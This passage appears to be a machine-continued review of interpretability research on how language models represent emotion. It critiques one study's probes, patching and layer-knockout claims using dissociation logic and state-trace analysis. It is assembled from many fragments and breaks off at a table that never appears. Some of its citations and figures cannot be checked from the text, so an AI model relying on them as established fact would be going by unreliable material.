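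How similar emotions appear in the activations can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose eight emotions lie at equal distances from neutral, and their directions, measured from neutral, have a cosine similarity of 0.8 for every pair, so they appear to overlap heavily. If the directions are measured from the average of the eight emotions instead, every pair has a cosine similarity of −0.14, and the same emotions appear to point slightly away from one another.

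Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, averaged six emotional versions of each scenario and used the result as a neutral baseline. This average is neutral only if the six emotions have nothing in common, since it retains whatever they share. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) removes directions found in neutral stories but does not subtract the average emotion, so its vectors can still contain a component that the emotions share.

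Sofroniew and colleagues tested their vectors on twelve user messages, each meant to suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog has died after fourteen years, and in another, a user unemployed for 18 months has received an eviction notice. Just before the model's reply, the activations generally aligned with the vector for the intended emotion. However, the messages exclude emotional language less strictly than Keeman's vignettes do. The one for guilt includes "I feel terrible", and the one for love includes "grateful".

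The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, which the researchers connect to the model's tendency to reply with empathy. It also rose before replies to more ordinary messages, including one about writing a boring sales report. Activations just before a reply therefore partly reflect what the model is about to write, so a signal common to many emotional messages may come from the reply.

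In a variant of the Tylenol test described earlier, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. The early layers showed no clear difference between the doses, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger one, so the model must have combined the number with the rest of the message by then. Because the vectors lack the shared component, the test can't show whether the model also represented the message with the larger dose as more emotional in general.

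### Directions measured from neutral

Subtracting the average for neutral examples keeps the component that emotions share. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) did this with Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, using recordings of ten people speaking in angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral voices. Kuli calculated a direction from neutral to each of the four emotions. A single direction accounted for 61% to 64% of their total squared length, compared with at most 25% if the four had been perpendicular and equally long.

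This shared direction did not represent all four emotions equally. Kuli calculated each emotion's direction separately for two halves of the speakers, so that similar voices could not make two emotions look alike. The anger directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.65, and anger and surprise were almost as similar, at 0.60. Happiness was also close to surprise, but sadness was much further from the other three.

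Anger, happiness and surprise usually involve high arousal, and sadness often doesn't, so the direction in Moshi looks more like arousal than emotion in general. A probe could still distinguish anger, happiness and surprise with up to 68% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. Arousal may stand out more in speech than in text because it affects a voice's volume, speed and pitch.

*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) found a possible component shared by different emotions in text. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Of 16,384 features, 310 were strongly active on emotional text and almost inactive on neutral text. Different emotions activated these 310 features in similar patterns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88, so the emotions shared most of them.

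The evidence is weak because the features came from only eight emotional and eight neutral texts. The neutral texts covered subjects such as scheduling, cooking and weather, so some features may respond to human conflict or high stakes rather than to emotion. Features in a typical sparse autoencoder also can't have negative values, which prevents two emotions from having opposite patterns and raises their similarity.

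### Valence and arousal

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. When Sofroniew and colleagues applied it to their 171 emotion vectors, the first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For 45 emotions with human ratings, positions along it correlated with valence at 0.81. The second component correlated with arousal at 0.66.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variance, almost the same as in Claude, and correlated with valence at 0.72. The second component correlated with arousal at 0.67, but Hollowell doesn't count this as a successful replication because it held only in later layers and when the analysis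 included all 171 emotions.

Some of this arrangement exists before the model processes the text. Hollowell also built emotion vectors from Gemma's token embeddings. Their first component had a correlation of 0.48 with valence, while the correlation for arousal was only 0.18. The stories' vocabulary therefore provides much of the valence information, and the model's layers seem to contribute more for arousal.

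Arousal became a stable part of the second principal component only from layer 27 of 46. Detection in Keeman's smaller Gemma model peaked at layer 4 or 5 of 42. This is some evidence against arousal explaining early detection, but principal components show only the largest directions of variation, so a probe could use a weaker arousal signal in earlier layers.

Other studies also found evidence of a strong valence direction. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found an axis with happiness and excitement at one end and anger and fear at the other. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) derived an axis from stories about nine emotions and used it to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The axis reached an AUROC of 0.832, close to the 0.837 of a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled examples.

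The evidence for arousal is less consistent. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, had models rate the valence and arousal of 27 emotion words, then looked for directions in the models' emotion vectors that matched the ratings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best combinations of principal components had correlations of 0.97 with valence and 0.87 with arousal for the emotions used to fit them. When the researchers tested the directions on 44,728 English words rated by humans, the correlations peaked at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal.

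On these two axes, the emotions form a rough circle, as they do in some psychological models. It would be natural to place neutral at the centre, where a linear detection probe would fail. But the circle gives no information about neutral. Sun and colleagues subtracted the neutral average from each emotion and then centred the vectors on their own average, which cancels the first subtraction:

$$(\mu_k-n)-(\bar{\mu}-n)=\mu_k-\bar{\mu}$$

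Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, kept the neutral label in their analysis. They trained a probe to separate each pair of labels in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and treated higher accuracy as greater distance between the labels. They drew a two-dimensional map that preserved these distances as well as possible. The labels formed a V, with neutral near the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. The map matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

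In a V-shaped arrangement, every emotion lies above neutral, so a linear probe can detect emotion by measuring how far up the V a text lies, which corresponds to arousal or intensity. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that steering the model towards either more pleasant or more unpleasant text also made its writing more aroused.

The V only roughly describes how the activations are arranged. The distances in Gemma spread over about 17 dimensions, so a two-dimensional map leaves out a lot. Choi and Weber also used only texts that the models had labelled correctly, about 19% of the total for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, and these may be unusually clear examples.

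Intensity could easily account for Keeman's detection scores, because the vignettes show the most intense form of each emotion. One way to test this is to train a detection probe on seven emotions and test it on the eighth. In the earlier artificial representation with a shared component of 4 and a category component of 2, the AUROC for the held-out emotion would be 0.997, compared with 0.5 if there were no shared component. Grief would be especially useful to hold out, given the position of sadness in Moshi. Keeman reports neither this kind of test nor a harder one on low-arousal emotions such as contentment.

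In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. Positive and negative film reviews were easiest to separate in the middle layers, with about 90% accuracy, while six specific emotions were easier to identify in early layers. At first, this seems to contradict the idea that models compute broad distinctions before specific ones.

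But separating positive from negative reviews isn't the same as detecting that a text is emotional, and neither task included neutral texts. The tasks also used different datasets. A review can praise the acting and criticise the plot, so judging it may require more processing than recognising the emotion in a short text with obvious emotional vocabulary. Running both tasks on the same texts would show whether the order depends on the labels or the datasets.

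### Keeman's clusters

Keeman used silhouette scores to compare two ways of grouping the emotional texts: by emotion, and by whether they came from the keyword-rich set or the vignettes. The texts grouped more strongly by set in four of the six models, all except the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and the base Gemma-2-9B. Neither grouping was distinct, as scores ranged only from 0.04 to 0.09 for emotion and from 0.07 to 0.13 for set.

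The comparison favours grouping by set because the silhouette compares a text's own group with the nearest of seven others when texts are grouped by emotion, but with only one other when they are grouped by set. The sets also differ in much more than keywords. The analysis compares emotional texts only with one another, so it doesn't measure how far they lie from neutral ones.

Keeman then compared the effects of emotion and topic on the activations. If the models represent grief itself, vignettes about grief over a death and grief over a ruined career should produce more similar activations than vignettes about different emotions on related topics. None of the 48 tests, one for each emotion in each model, was significant after correction for multiple testing. The two strongest results were both for grief, with uncorrected *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.006. If the tests were independent, chance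 alone would produce at least two *p*-values below 0.01 about 8% of the time.

These results don't show that the models encode topic instead of emotion. Keeman estimates that most of the tests had a 20% to 40% chance of finding a difference of the size observed, and that reliable tests would need about three times as many vignettes. Keeman's larger set has only twice as many intense vignettes per emotion, and it still has four on each topic.

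Keeman also reports the average cosine similarity between activations for keyword-rich texts and those for vignettes. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, it was 0.887 when the texts had the same emotion and 0.780 when they had different emotions. In the other four models reported, the two averages differed by no more than 0.015, and almost all the averages were above 0.93. Raw activations share a large component whatever the text is about, which is why other studies subtract an average first.

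These results also contain errors or inconsistencies. For the base Llama-3-8B, the difference between the averages is 0.011 in one table and 0.001 in another. Two of the five effect sizes have the opposite sign from the difference they describe.

Instruction tuning did not consistently make activations group more by emotion in these three models: the silhouette for emotion rose from 0.044 to 0.091 in Llama-3-8B, fell from 0.089 to 0.038 in Gemma-2-9B, and hardly changed in Llama-3.2-1B. Keeman nevertheless suggests that tuning rearranges activations so that they group by emotion. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared the pattern of similarities among 21 categories in base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. In five of them, including Llama 3.1 8B, the two versions' patterns correlated at 0.92 or higher, so tuning had changed the arrangement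 very little.

Differences in method could explain why the two studies disagree. Jeong subtracted the average over all categories, but Keeman did not. In a separate analysis of two models, Jeong found that changing parts of the extraction procedure, such as the prompts, token position or baseline, could reduce the correlation between two sets of emotion vectors from the same model to about 0.02.

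### Perpendicular directions

Keido Labs lists a project called "Orthogonal Subspaces" as ongoing and reports that detection and identification occupy perpendicular directions in the residual stream. No paper describing the project's methods or results appears to have been published by December 2026. If the finding holds, moving an activation along the detection direction would leave the readings for identification unchanged, but this would not show that different parts of the model compute detection and identification.

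A single mechanism can easily produce perpendicular directions. In the notation used above, the shared component is perpendicular to the category component of emotion *k* when

$$(\bar{\mu}-n)\cdot(\mu_k-\bar{\mu})=0$$

The shared component is perpendicular to the category component of emotion *k* whenever that emotion lies exactly as far along the shared direction as the average emotion does. If all eight emotions are equally far along it, the shared component is perpendicular to every category component. Keeman chose the most intense form of each emotion, which makes roughly equal distances more likely. The directions could therefore be perpendicular because the texts are similar in intensity.

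Unrelated directions are also nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. With 2,048 dimensions, as in Llama-3.2-1B, about 95% of random pairs have a cosine similarity within 0.04 of zero, or an angle between 87 and 93 degrees. Probes trained on few texts have noisy weights, which moves the similarity between two probes towards zero. The shared component doesn't help an eight-way probe distinguish emotions, so regularization tends to keep the probe's weights small along that direction.

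The angle between two directions doesn't show which parts of the model produced them, because one attention layer could write to both directions, or two layers could write to the same one. Evidence that the model detects emotion and identifies which emotion it is through separate computations would have to come from interfering with the model, for example by erasing one direction or disabling the components that write to it, and then measuring both abilities.

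## What a selective loss can show

Keeman's case for two computations begins with a selective loss. When a text has no emotion keywords, identification gets worse but detection does not. Neuropsychologists reason in the same way when they infer how the mind is organised from which abilities brain damage destroys or spares. They have found several ways this inference can go wrong, and most apply to language models too.

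### The argument in steps

Keeman doesn't set the argument out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. Without emotion keywords, identification scores fall and detection scores do not.
2. If one process produced both scores, anything that weakened the process would lower both.
3. Removing keywords must therefore weaken something that identification needs and detection doesn't.
4. If identification needs something that detection doesn't, the model computes the two separately.
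5. Detection also peaks in earlier layers, so it is the first of two stages.

The first step has two known problems. The two sets of texts differ in more than keywords, and Keeman reports no detection score for the keyword-rich set. The argument would be at its strongest if a researcher masked the keywords in a single set of texts, gave every text a neutral partner, and found the same pattern of scores in all six models. Only the keywords would then differ between the conditions, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the pattern.

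The conclusion would still depend on three assumptions: that a weaker process would visibly lower both scores, that two abilities with different requirements must use separate computations, and that an earlier peak means an earlier stage.

### A uniform loss that looks selective

The artificial representation described earlier, with a shared component *a* and a category component *b*, shows how much a signal can weaken before a near-perfect detection score falls. The table gives the AUROC and *d′* for each task.

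| Signal | Detection AUROC | Identification AUROC | Detection *d′* | Identification *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 8, *b* = 4 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| Both halved: *a* = 4, *b* = 2 | 0.998 | 0.935 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Only *b* halved: *a* = 8, *b* = 2 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| Both quartered: *a* = 2, *b* = 1 | 0.925 | 0.775 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Both cut to an eighth: *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 | 0.764 | 0.647 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

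Halving the whole signal halves *d′* for both tasks, but the detection AUROC falls by only 0.2 points, while the identification AUROC falls by 6.4. A researcher who saw only the AUROCs would report a selective loss of identification, although both signals had weakened by the same proportion.

Halving only the category component is a selective loss, but it produces almost the same AUROCs as a uniform loss. Five-fold cross-validation on Keeman's 192 texts compares about 1,840 pairs of emotional and neutral texts, and the two losses would differ by about four wrongly ranked pairs.

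If the whole signal keeps weakening, the pattern eventually reverses. Halving *a* from 2 to 1 and *b* from 1 to 0.5 lowers detection by 16 points and identification by 13. Uniform weakening can therefore look like damage mainly to identification when the signal is strong, and mainly to detection when it is weak.

Keeman's scores are compatible with a uniform loss if detection started with a high enough *d′*. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, identification scored 0.999 with keywords and 0.933 without them, so its *d′* fell by about half, from 4.4 to 2.1. Detection without keywords had a *d′* of at least about 4.7. If detection lost the same proportion, its *d′* with keywords must have been at least 9.6.

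Values of that size are plausible, since Hai and Li found some much larger ones for demographic information. In the artificial representation, the shared component would need to be about 2.3 times as strong as the category component, which is equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.84 between emotions when measured from neutral. A loss confined to identification would fit Keeman's scores equally well, so we can't tell from those scores which kind of loss occurred.

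### Earlier layers and earlier stages

A similar problem affects the evidence from depth, since a single signal that grows through the layers also makes detection peak first. To calculate the delay, let the shared component be 4*s* and the category component 2*s* at every layer, where *s* is the strength of the whole signal. Then *d′* is 4.06*s* for detection and 2.14*s* for identification. An AUROC of 0.99 requires a *d′* of 3.29, so the two tasks reach it at

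$$s_{\text{detection}} = \frac{3.29}{4.06} \approx 0.81 \qquad s_{\text{identification}} = \frac{3.29}{2.14} \approx 1.54$$

If *s* rises evenly from 0 to 2 over 16 layers, detection reaches an AUROC of 0.99 at layer 7 and identification reaches it at layer 13, even though no layer specialises in detection. The order is the same for any AUROC threshold, because identification always requires a signal 1.9 times as strong as detection does.

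Scores from intermediate layers would be more informative than the location of the peaks. With this signal, which grows in fixed proportions, identification would already be at 0.89 when detection reached 0.99. If a model's identification score were still close to 0.5 at that point, its shared component must have appeared first, and such a signal could not explain the order.

Vision researchers have faced the same question about the order of human judgements. People usually decide whether a photograph shows a natural or a man-made scene faster than they decide whether it shows a beach, and many researchers took this as a sign that the brain makes the broad judgement first. Sofer, Crouzet and Serre (2015), in *Explaining the Timing of Natural Scene Understanding with a Computational Model*, proposed instead that the broad judgement is easier. They described each photograph with 512 numbers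 that summarised its visual structure, then trained a logistic regression on those numbers for each distinction. Keeman's probes have the same design but use a model's activations instead of image features. Sofer and colleagues used their classifiers' error rates to measure how difficult each photograph was for each distinction.

In their first experiment, eight people saw each photograph for 7 milliseconds and had to respond within half a second. They were faster and more accurate on the photographs that the classifiers rarely got wrong. For the second experiment, the researchers chose one set of scenes in which the broad distinction was easier and another in which the specific distinction was easier. Brown University (2015), where Serre worked, reports that half of the 24 volunteers saw each set. Those who saw the second set made the specific judgement faster and more accurately than the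 broad one. Serre concluded that the two judgements do not happen in sequence, but allowed that some hierarchy might exist alongside the effect of difficulty.

*Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination* used a different method to separate difficulty from delay, fitting a drift-diffusion model to people's responses. In this model, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for a decision. The fit gives separate estimates of the rate of build-up, the threshold, and the time spent on everything other than the decision. Broad and specific judgements differed mainly in the rate. The time spent outside the decision did not change significantly for birds or vehicles, although it might have if specific judgements needed an extra stage. It was longer for other animals, which were targets only in the broad task.

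A researcher could try to reverse the order for emotion as well, by making identification easier than detection. Identification could require only telling joy from rage, which are very different, while detection could require separating mildly emotional texts from the dramatic but unemotional events in crowd-enVENT. If identification then peaked in earlier layers than detection, the order would depend on difficulty. If detection still peaked first, the case for an early detection stage would be much stronger.

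Keeman's analogy with the brain gives little independent support to such a stage. Its fast pathway is the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's "low road", which bypasses the cortex and runs through the thalamus to the amygdala, a structure involved in responses to threat. In *Emotion processing and the amygdala* (2010), Pessoa and Adolphs reviewed the anatomical and physiological evidence for a subcortical route that carries visual information, and argued that it does not play a prominent part in how humans process emotional images. They continued the dispute in *Emotion and the brain* (2011), a response to a letter by de Gelder and colleagues.

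Keeman also cites recordings in which the brain responds to emotional significance after about 100 to 200 milliseconds and identifies the category of emotion after about 250 to 400. These timings are ambiguous in the same way as the layers, because an easier decision may finish sooner without belonging to an earlier stage.

### Single and double dissociation

When a patient does badly on one task and normally on another, neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation. In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Tim Shallice discussed a weakness of this evidence that resembles the ceiling problem. The failed task may need more of a resource that both tasks share, so mild damage to a single system affects that task first. The usual remedy is to find a double dissociation, in which another patient has the opposite pattern.

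A double dissociation in a language model would require one manipulation that lowers identification but spares detection, and another that does the reverse. Keeman believes that removing keywords does the first. A difference in difficulty could not explain both results. If a single variable determined both scores, and increasing it never lowered either, a condition with better detection could not also have worse identification.

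Keeman has evidence only for the first manipulation. The untested prediction about milder emotions in *AIPsy-Affect* could supply the second.

A double dissociation would still not prove that the model has separate computations. Shallice warned that a double dissociation can arise in a system without separate parts, such as one whose resources vary gradually from region to region. In the artificial representation, texts that weaken only *a* and texts that weaken only *b* would together produce a double dissociation, whether one component of the model or several wrote the vector.

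In a study of patients, patients and healthy people take the same test, so differences in their scores reflect differences between the people. Keeman's keyword experiment instead keeps the model the same and changes the texts. If a photograph of tomatoes is printed in black and white, viewers can still see that there are tomatoes but have trouble telling which are ripe. This shows that judging ripeness depends on colour, but not whether the viewer's brain has separate mechanisms for the two judgements. Disabling part of a model resembles brain damage much more closely than editing its input does.

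### Patients who sorted faces by pleasantness

The closest human parallel to Keeman's claim comes from semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys a person's knowledge of what words and things mean. In *Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss*, Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues (2014) gave three patients photographs of faces posing anger, disgust, fear, sadness, happiness or a neutral expression. The patients sorted them into whatever groups they found meaningful. One patient, EG, made three piles and described them as "happy", "nothing" and "rough".

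The researchers counted a face as an error when its expression differed from most others in its pile. The table groups their error rates by type. Confusing an emotional face with a neutral one is a failure of detection, and confusing two negative emotions is a failure of identification.

| Person | Piles | Two negative emotions confused | Emotional and neutral confused | Positive and negative confused |
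|---|---|---|---|---|
| EG | 3 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 1.7% |
| FZ | 4 | 44.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CP | 4 | 36.1% | 0% | 2.8% |
| 44 healthy people (average) | 7.8 | 21.7% | 7.5% | 0.8% |

FZ and CP never confused emotional and neutral faces, but they often grouped different negative emotions together. EG's detection was less clearly intact, because EG's error rate was almost twice the healthy group's. The evidence that CP lost identification is also weaker than for the other two, because CP's difference from the healthy group had a one-tailed *p*-value of 0.058.

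The error rates for negative emotions are hard to interpret on their own. Negative faces made up two thirds of the set. Someone who recognised every emotion but chose to put all the negative faces in one pile would have an error rate of 50%, because three of the four negative expressions would count as errors. EG's 46.7% could therefore reflect a choice about how to sort the faces.

Further tasks made that explanation unlikely for FZ and CP. When the researchers labelled six piles with the names of the expressions, FZ still confused negative emotions for 27.8% of the faces and CP for 31.4%. CP asked, "What is anger?" Both patients sorted the photographs perfectly by who was shown. They also did better when each pile started with an example face, and EG did that task perfectly. The patients could evidently see that the expressions differed, but seemed not to know what the expressions meant.

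Lindquist and colleagues considered whether pleasantness might be easier to judge than emotion. They replied that healthy people could also have sorted by pleasantness but sorted by emotion instead, and that extra help did not stop the patients from sorting by pleasantness. The first reply shows which categories healthy people preferred, but not that the two judgements were equally difficult. Healthy people confused negative emotions with one another much more often than they confused emotional faces with neutral ones or positive faces with negative ones. The patients may therefore have lost only the harder ability.

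A group of patients with the opposite pattern would have answered this objection. The researchers did not include one because people with other forms of dementia can fail at sorting for many reasons, including poor attention and impulsiveness.

A larger study of the same disease found that judgements of pleasantness were also impaired. *When affect overlaps with concept* compared 16 patients with 20 healthy people on ten expressions, including embarrassment, in photographs and videos. The patients more often mistook a pleasant emotion for an unpleasant one or the reverse. Patients who knew less about emotion concepts made more of these errors, and overall disease severity did not explain this relationship. The two studies' results may differ because the task with ten expressions was harder and so could reveal a loss that the sorting task missed.

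This disagreement matters for how Keeman interprets the keyword effect. Keeman connects it with the theory, associated with Lindquist's co-author Lisa Feldman Barrett, that people construct specific emotions partly from concepts and vocabulary. If broad judgements of pleasantness depend on the same knowledge, the human evidence suggests that losing it harms both sensing an emotion and naming it, rather than only naming, and that the harm to sensing is harder to see.

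### Detecting an object and knowing what it is

In 2005, the neuroscientists Kalanit Grill-Spector and Nancy Kanwisher argued the opposite about vision. They flashed images for varying lengths of time. People could name an object's basic category, such as a face or a car, as accurately as they could tell whether an object was there, but they needed longer exposures to recognise a particular face or type of car. According to *Object Localization Does Not Imply Awareness of Object Category*, these findings suggested that the visual system handles detection and basic categorisation at the same level of processing.

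Michael Mack and three colleagues challenged this in 2008 by making the objects harder to recognise. Turning the images upside down made people worse at categorising objects but did not significantly change detection. Degrading the images also harmed categorisation more than detection. According to *Knowing An Object Is There Does Not Necessarily Mean You Know What It Is*, a summary from the researchers' own Temporal Dynamics Learning Center, detection and categorisation are separate decisions that rely on different visual information.

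Equal scores for intact objects were therefore weak evidence for a single mechanism. The artificial representation also gives equal scores when *a* and *b* are both 4, even though the two probes depend on different components. Keeman similarly notes that identification scores near 1 on keyword-rich texts would hide any difference from detection.

The experiments with inverted and degraded images show that categorisation can get worse while detection does not, but they changed the images, much as Keeman changed the texts. An upside-down dog is still clearly an object, although its features are no longer in their usual places. A single visual system could therefore pass on both kinds of information and still be worse at categorising inverted objects. These experiments have an advantage over Keeman's because they varied the exposure times, and very brief images can keep detection below its maximum,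 so that a loss in detection would be visible.

### State-trace analysis

Also in 1988, the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued that dissociations are the wrong pattern to look for. They proposed asking whether a single underlying variable could produce all the scores on two tasks, whatever the exact relationship between that variable and each score. This is the question behind state-trace analysis, a method Donald Bamber introduced in 1979.

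A state-trace plot has one task's score on each axis and a point for each experimental condition. If a single variable determines both scores, and neither score falls as the variable rises, all the points must lie on one line or curve that never goes down. Any two conditions *i* and *j* must then satisfy

$$D_i > D_j \;\Rightarrow\; I_i \geq I_j$$

where *D* is the detection score and *I* the identification score. With two or more underlying variables, the points are free to leave the curve. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, which used the method to study judgements of grammar, describes such departures as overwhelmingly more likely when several processes are at work.

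The curve can have any shape as long as it doesn't go down, so the method is much less vulnerable to misleading scales. Switching from AUROC to *d′* would stretch the axes but leave the order of the points unchanged, and a ceiling appears as a flat or vertical stretch. A dissociation is neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring more than one variable. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* notes that many well-known dissociations disappear under this analysis because they depended on assuming a straight-line relationship between the underlying variable and the score.

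Keeman's scores for keyword-free texts show why the ceiling is an obstacle. Five of the six models have a detection score of 1.000, while their identification scores range from 0.933 to 0.989, a pattern that a single variable could easily produce. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B is technically an exception, because its detection score is slightly lower (0.999) but its identification score (0.987) is higher than those of three other models. In five-fold cross-validation, that difference in detection would correspond to about two wrongly ranked pairs of texts, far too few to reject a single variable.

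Points off the curve can mean that there are at least two underlying variables, but *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* points out that the assumption of a consistently rising relationship could be false instead. For example, a model might identify moderate anger better than extreme anger because extreme anger looks more like terror. Points on a single curve don't prove that there is only one variable either. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of face recognition, explains that several variables can produce a single curve if they always change together. Trying different manipulations makes such variables less likely to go unnoticed.

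Random error also moves points off the curve, so a researcher needs a statistical test. *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing* recommends a Bayesian comparison of how well the two explanations fit the data. A conventional significance test treats one explanation as the default and cannot provide evidence in its favour.

### A test for emotion

A state-trace test for emotion would need detection scores well below 1. A researcher could lower them by using milder emotions, harder neutral texts, or only the opening sentences of each vignette. Testing several levels of intensity, with and without keywords at each level, would provide points along the curve.

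The decisive test compares identification scores between conditions with equal detection scores. Suppose the two components are equally strong in texts with keywords, but the shared component is twice as strong as the category component in texts without them. If a researcher chooses mild texts with keywords and more intense texts without them, so that detection has an AUROC of 0.90 for both, identification would be 0.90 for the texts with keywords and 0.75 for those without. If one variable determined both detection and identification, and neither score was at a ceiling, the two identification scores would also have to be equal.

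Adding different amounts of random noise to the activations would produce a reference curve showing how the detection and identification scores fall when the whole signal weakens uniformly. In the artificial representation, adding noise with a standard deviation of √3 raises the total standard deviation from 1 to 2, which has the same effect on the scores as halving the signal. With this curve, the researcher could see whether removing keywords lowers identification further than uniform weakening would.

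These comparisons need more texts than Keeman has. Even if each of the 48 moderate vignettes had a neutral partner, a detection AUROC of 0.90 would have a 95% interval of about 0.84 to 0.96, by a standard approximation. For the keyword-free texts in the example, detection scores across that range would correspond to identification scores from 0.70 to 0.82, so only a large difference between texts with and without keywords would be convincing.

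### Information, directions and computations

A clear result from such a test would support the fairly modest conclusion that detection and identification depend on different *information*. Keyword-free vignettes might contain strong signs that something important has happened but weaker signs of which emotion it caused. This difference would come partly from the texts, and human readers might show the same pattern. Keeman's finding that identification falls is consistent with this explanation, but detection is at ceiling, so we can't tell whether the information it depends on falls too.

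A stronger conclusion is that the model represents the two kinds of information along different directions in its activations. A researcher could test this without AUROC by measuring how far texts lie from neutral along the shared direction and from other emotions along the category directions. These distances have no maximum, so they could show a loss even when the detection score is perfect. If removing keywords shortened the category distances but left the shared one unchanged, the loss would be selective in the activations as well as in the scores.

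The strongest conclusion, and the one that Keeman draws, is that the model performs different *computations*. Different directions are not enough for this, because one operation can write to several directions at once. Suppose that a single attention layer summarises each scene. For a funeral it adds 4*u* + 2*e*<sub>grief</sub> to the residual stream, where *u* is the shared direction and *e*<sub>grief</sub> is the direction for grief. For a scene that could suggest either grief or terror, it adds

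$$4u + e_{\text{grief}} + e_{\text{terror}}$$

The shared component is as strong as before, so detection barely changes. But a probe can no longer distinguish which of the two emotions the author intended, so identification falls. The loss is selective, and detection and identification rely on different information and different directions, yet the same layer computes both. To show that the computations are separate, a researcher would have to disable parts of the model and find some that matter only for identification and others that matter only for detection.

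## Experiments that intervene on the model

Keeman intervened on the models by copying activations from one text's run into another's and by disabling single layers. In both experiments, Keeman measured only which emotion the model named, not whether it could still distinguish emotional text from neutral text, so the results can't show that one ability fails without the other. A much better test would erase the shared component and the category component in turn and measure both abilities each time.

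### Patching from one text into another

Keeman copied the residual stream at the prompt's final colon from a source text to a target text. Either both texts came from the same set, or the source came from a keyword-rich set and the target from a keyword-free one. The table shows the success rate at the best layer for each condition.

| Source and target | Llama-3.2-1B instruct | Llama-3-8B instruct | Gemma-2-9B base |
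|---|---|---|---|
| Both keyword-rich | 75.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Both keyword-free | 44.6% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Keyword-rich into keyword-free, same emotion (8 pairs) | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Keyword-rich into keyword-free, different emotions (17 pairs) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all the models, patches between sets succeeded 75% to 87.5% of the time when the emotions matched, and more often when they differed. Keeman found this striking and concluded that patches transfer a general signal that the text is emotionally important, rather than a particular emotion, and that the model then identifies the target's own emotion. On this view, activations from a text about rage can help a model recognise grief.

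This interpretation is based on a difference of one pair of texts. In each of the three models in the table, patching succeeded for 7 of 8 pairs with matching emotions and all 17 pairs with different emotions. A single failure among the 25 pairs would fall among the 8 matching ones 32% of the time by chance. The result is the same in all three models, but if Keeman used the same pairs for each, one awkward text could explain all three failures.

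### What counted as success

Keeman's description of the method defines success as a shift in the model's prediction towards the source's emotion, and so does the figure caption. The interpretation needs a different definition. Suppose that a researcher patches activations from a rage text into a grief vignette:

- If success means answering "rage", a rate of 100% shows that the patch always transferred the particular emotion, which is the opposite of Keeman's conclusion.
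- If success means answering "grief", the result fits Keeman's conclusion. It also fits a patch that did nothing, because the paper doesn't report how often the models labelled these vignettes correctly without one.
- If success means only that "rage" became more probable, then some information about the particular emotion was probably transferred. The chance level would be closer to 50% than to the 12.5% that Keeman uses.

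Pairs with matching emotions can't settle the matter, because the source's emotion and the target's emotion are the same answer.

The numbers fit the definition in the caption better. The percentages and confidence intervals for patches within a set are consistent with a sample of 56 pairs (44.6%, for example, is 25 out of 56), and with eight emotions there are exactly 56 ways to choose a source and a target with different emotions. The natural measure for such pairs is whether the model gives the source's emotion, as in the patching by Tak and colleagues that Keeman set out to replicate.

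If patching transfers particular emotions, that would also explain why the success rates differ between conditions. Texts with keywords should carry a stronger category signal than the vignettes. Patching from a keyword-rich text into a vignette had the highest success rate, which fits a strong source and a weak target. Patching between vignettes had the lowest, which fits a weak source. Patching from a vignette into a keyword-rich text should then succeed even less often, but Keeman doesn't report that condition.

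The depth of the patches fits this explanation too. In Llama-3-8B, the patch whose source and target had different emotions worked best at layer 26 of 32. Replacing the residual stream there discards everything the model has computed at the final token. For Keeman's interpretation to be right, the last few layers would have to recover the target's emotion from earlier tokens. They may be able to, but a simpler explanation is that the copied vector already contained the source's emotion and the model output that emotion.

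The published description doesn't make clear which definition the program used, but Keeman released the code, and the lines that score each pair should show it. A clearer report would give the share of answers that matched the source, the target or neither, both with and without the patch, and would include patches from neutral texts. If Keeman's interpretation is right, a patch from any emotional text, but not from a neutral one, should improve the model's answers about a vignette.

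### Knocking out layers

In the knockout experiments, Keeman replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward sublayer with zeros and measured how much less accurately the model named the emotion. Removing attention layer 9 from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B did the most damage, reducing accuracy by 52.5% on keyword-rich texts and 91.7% on keyword-free ones.

Keeman called a layer critical if removing it lowered accuracy by more than 20%. The table gives the number of critical layers of each type.

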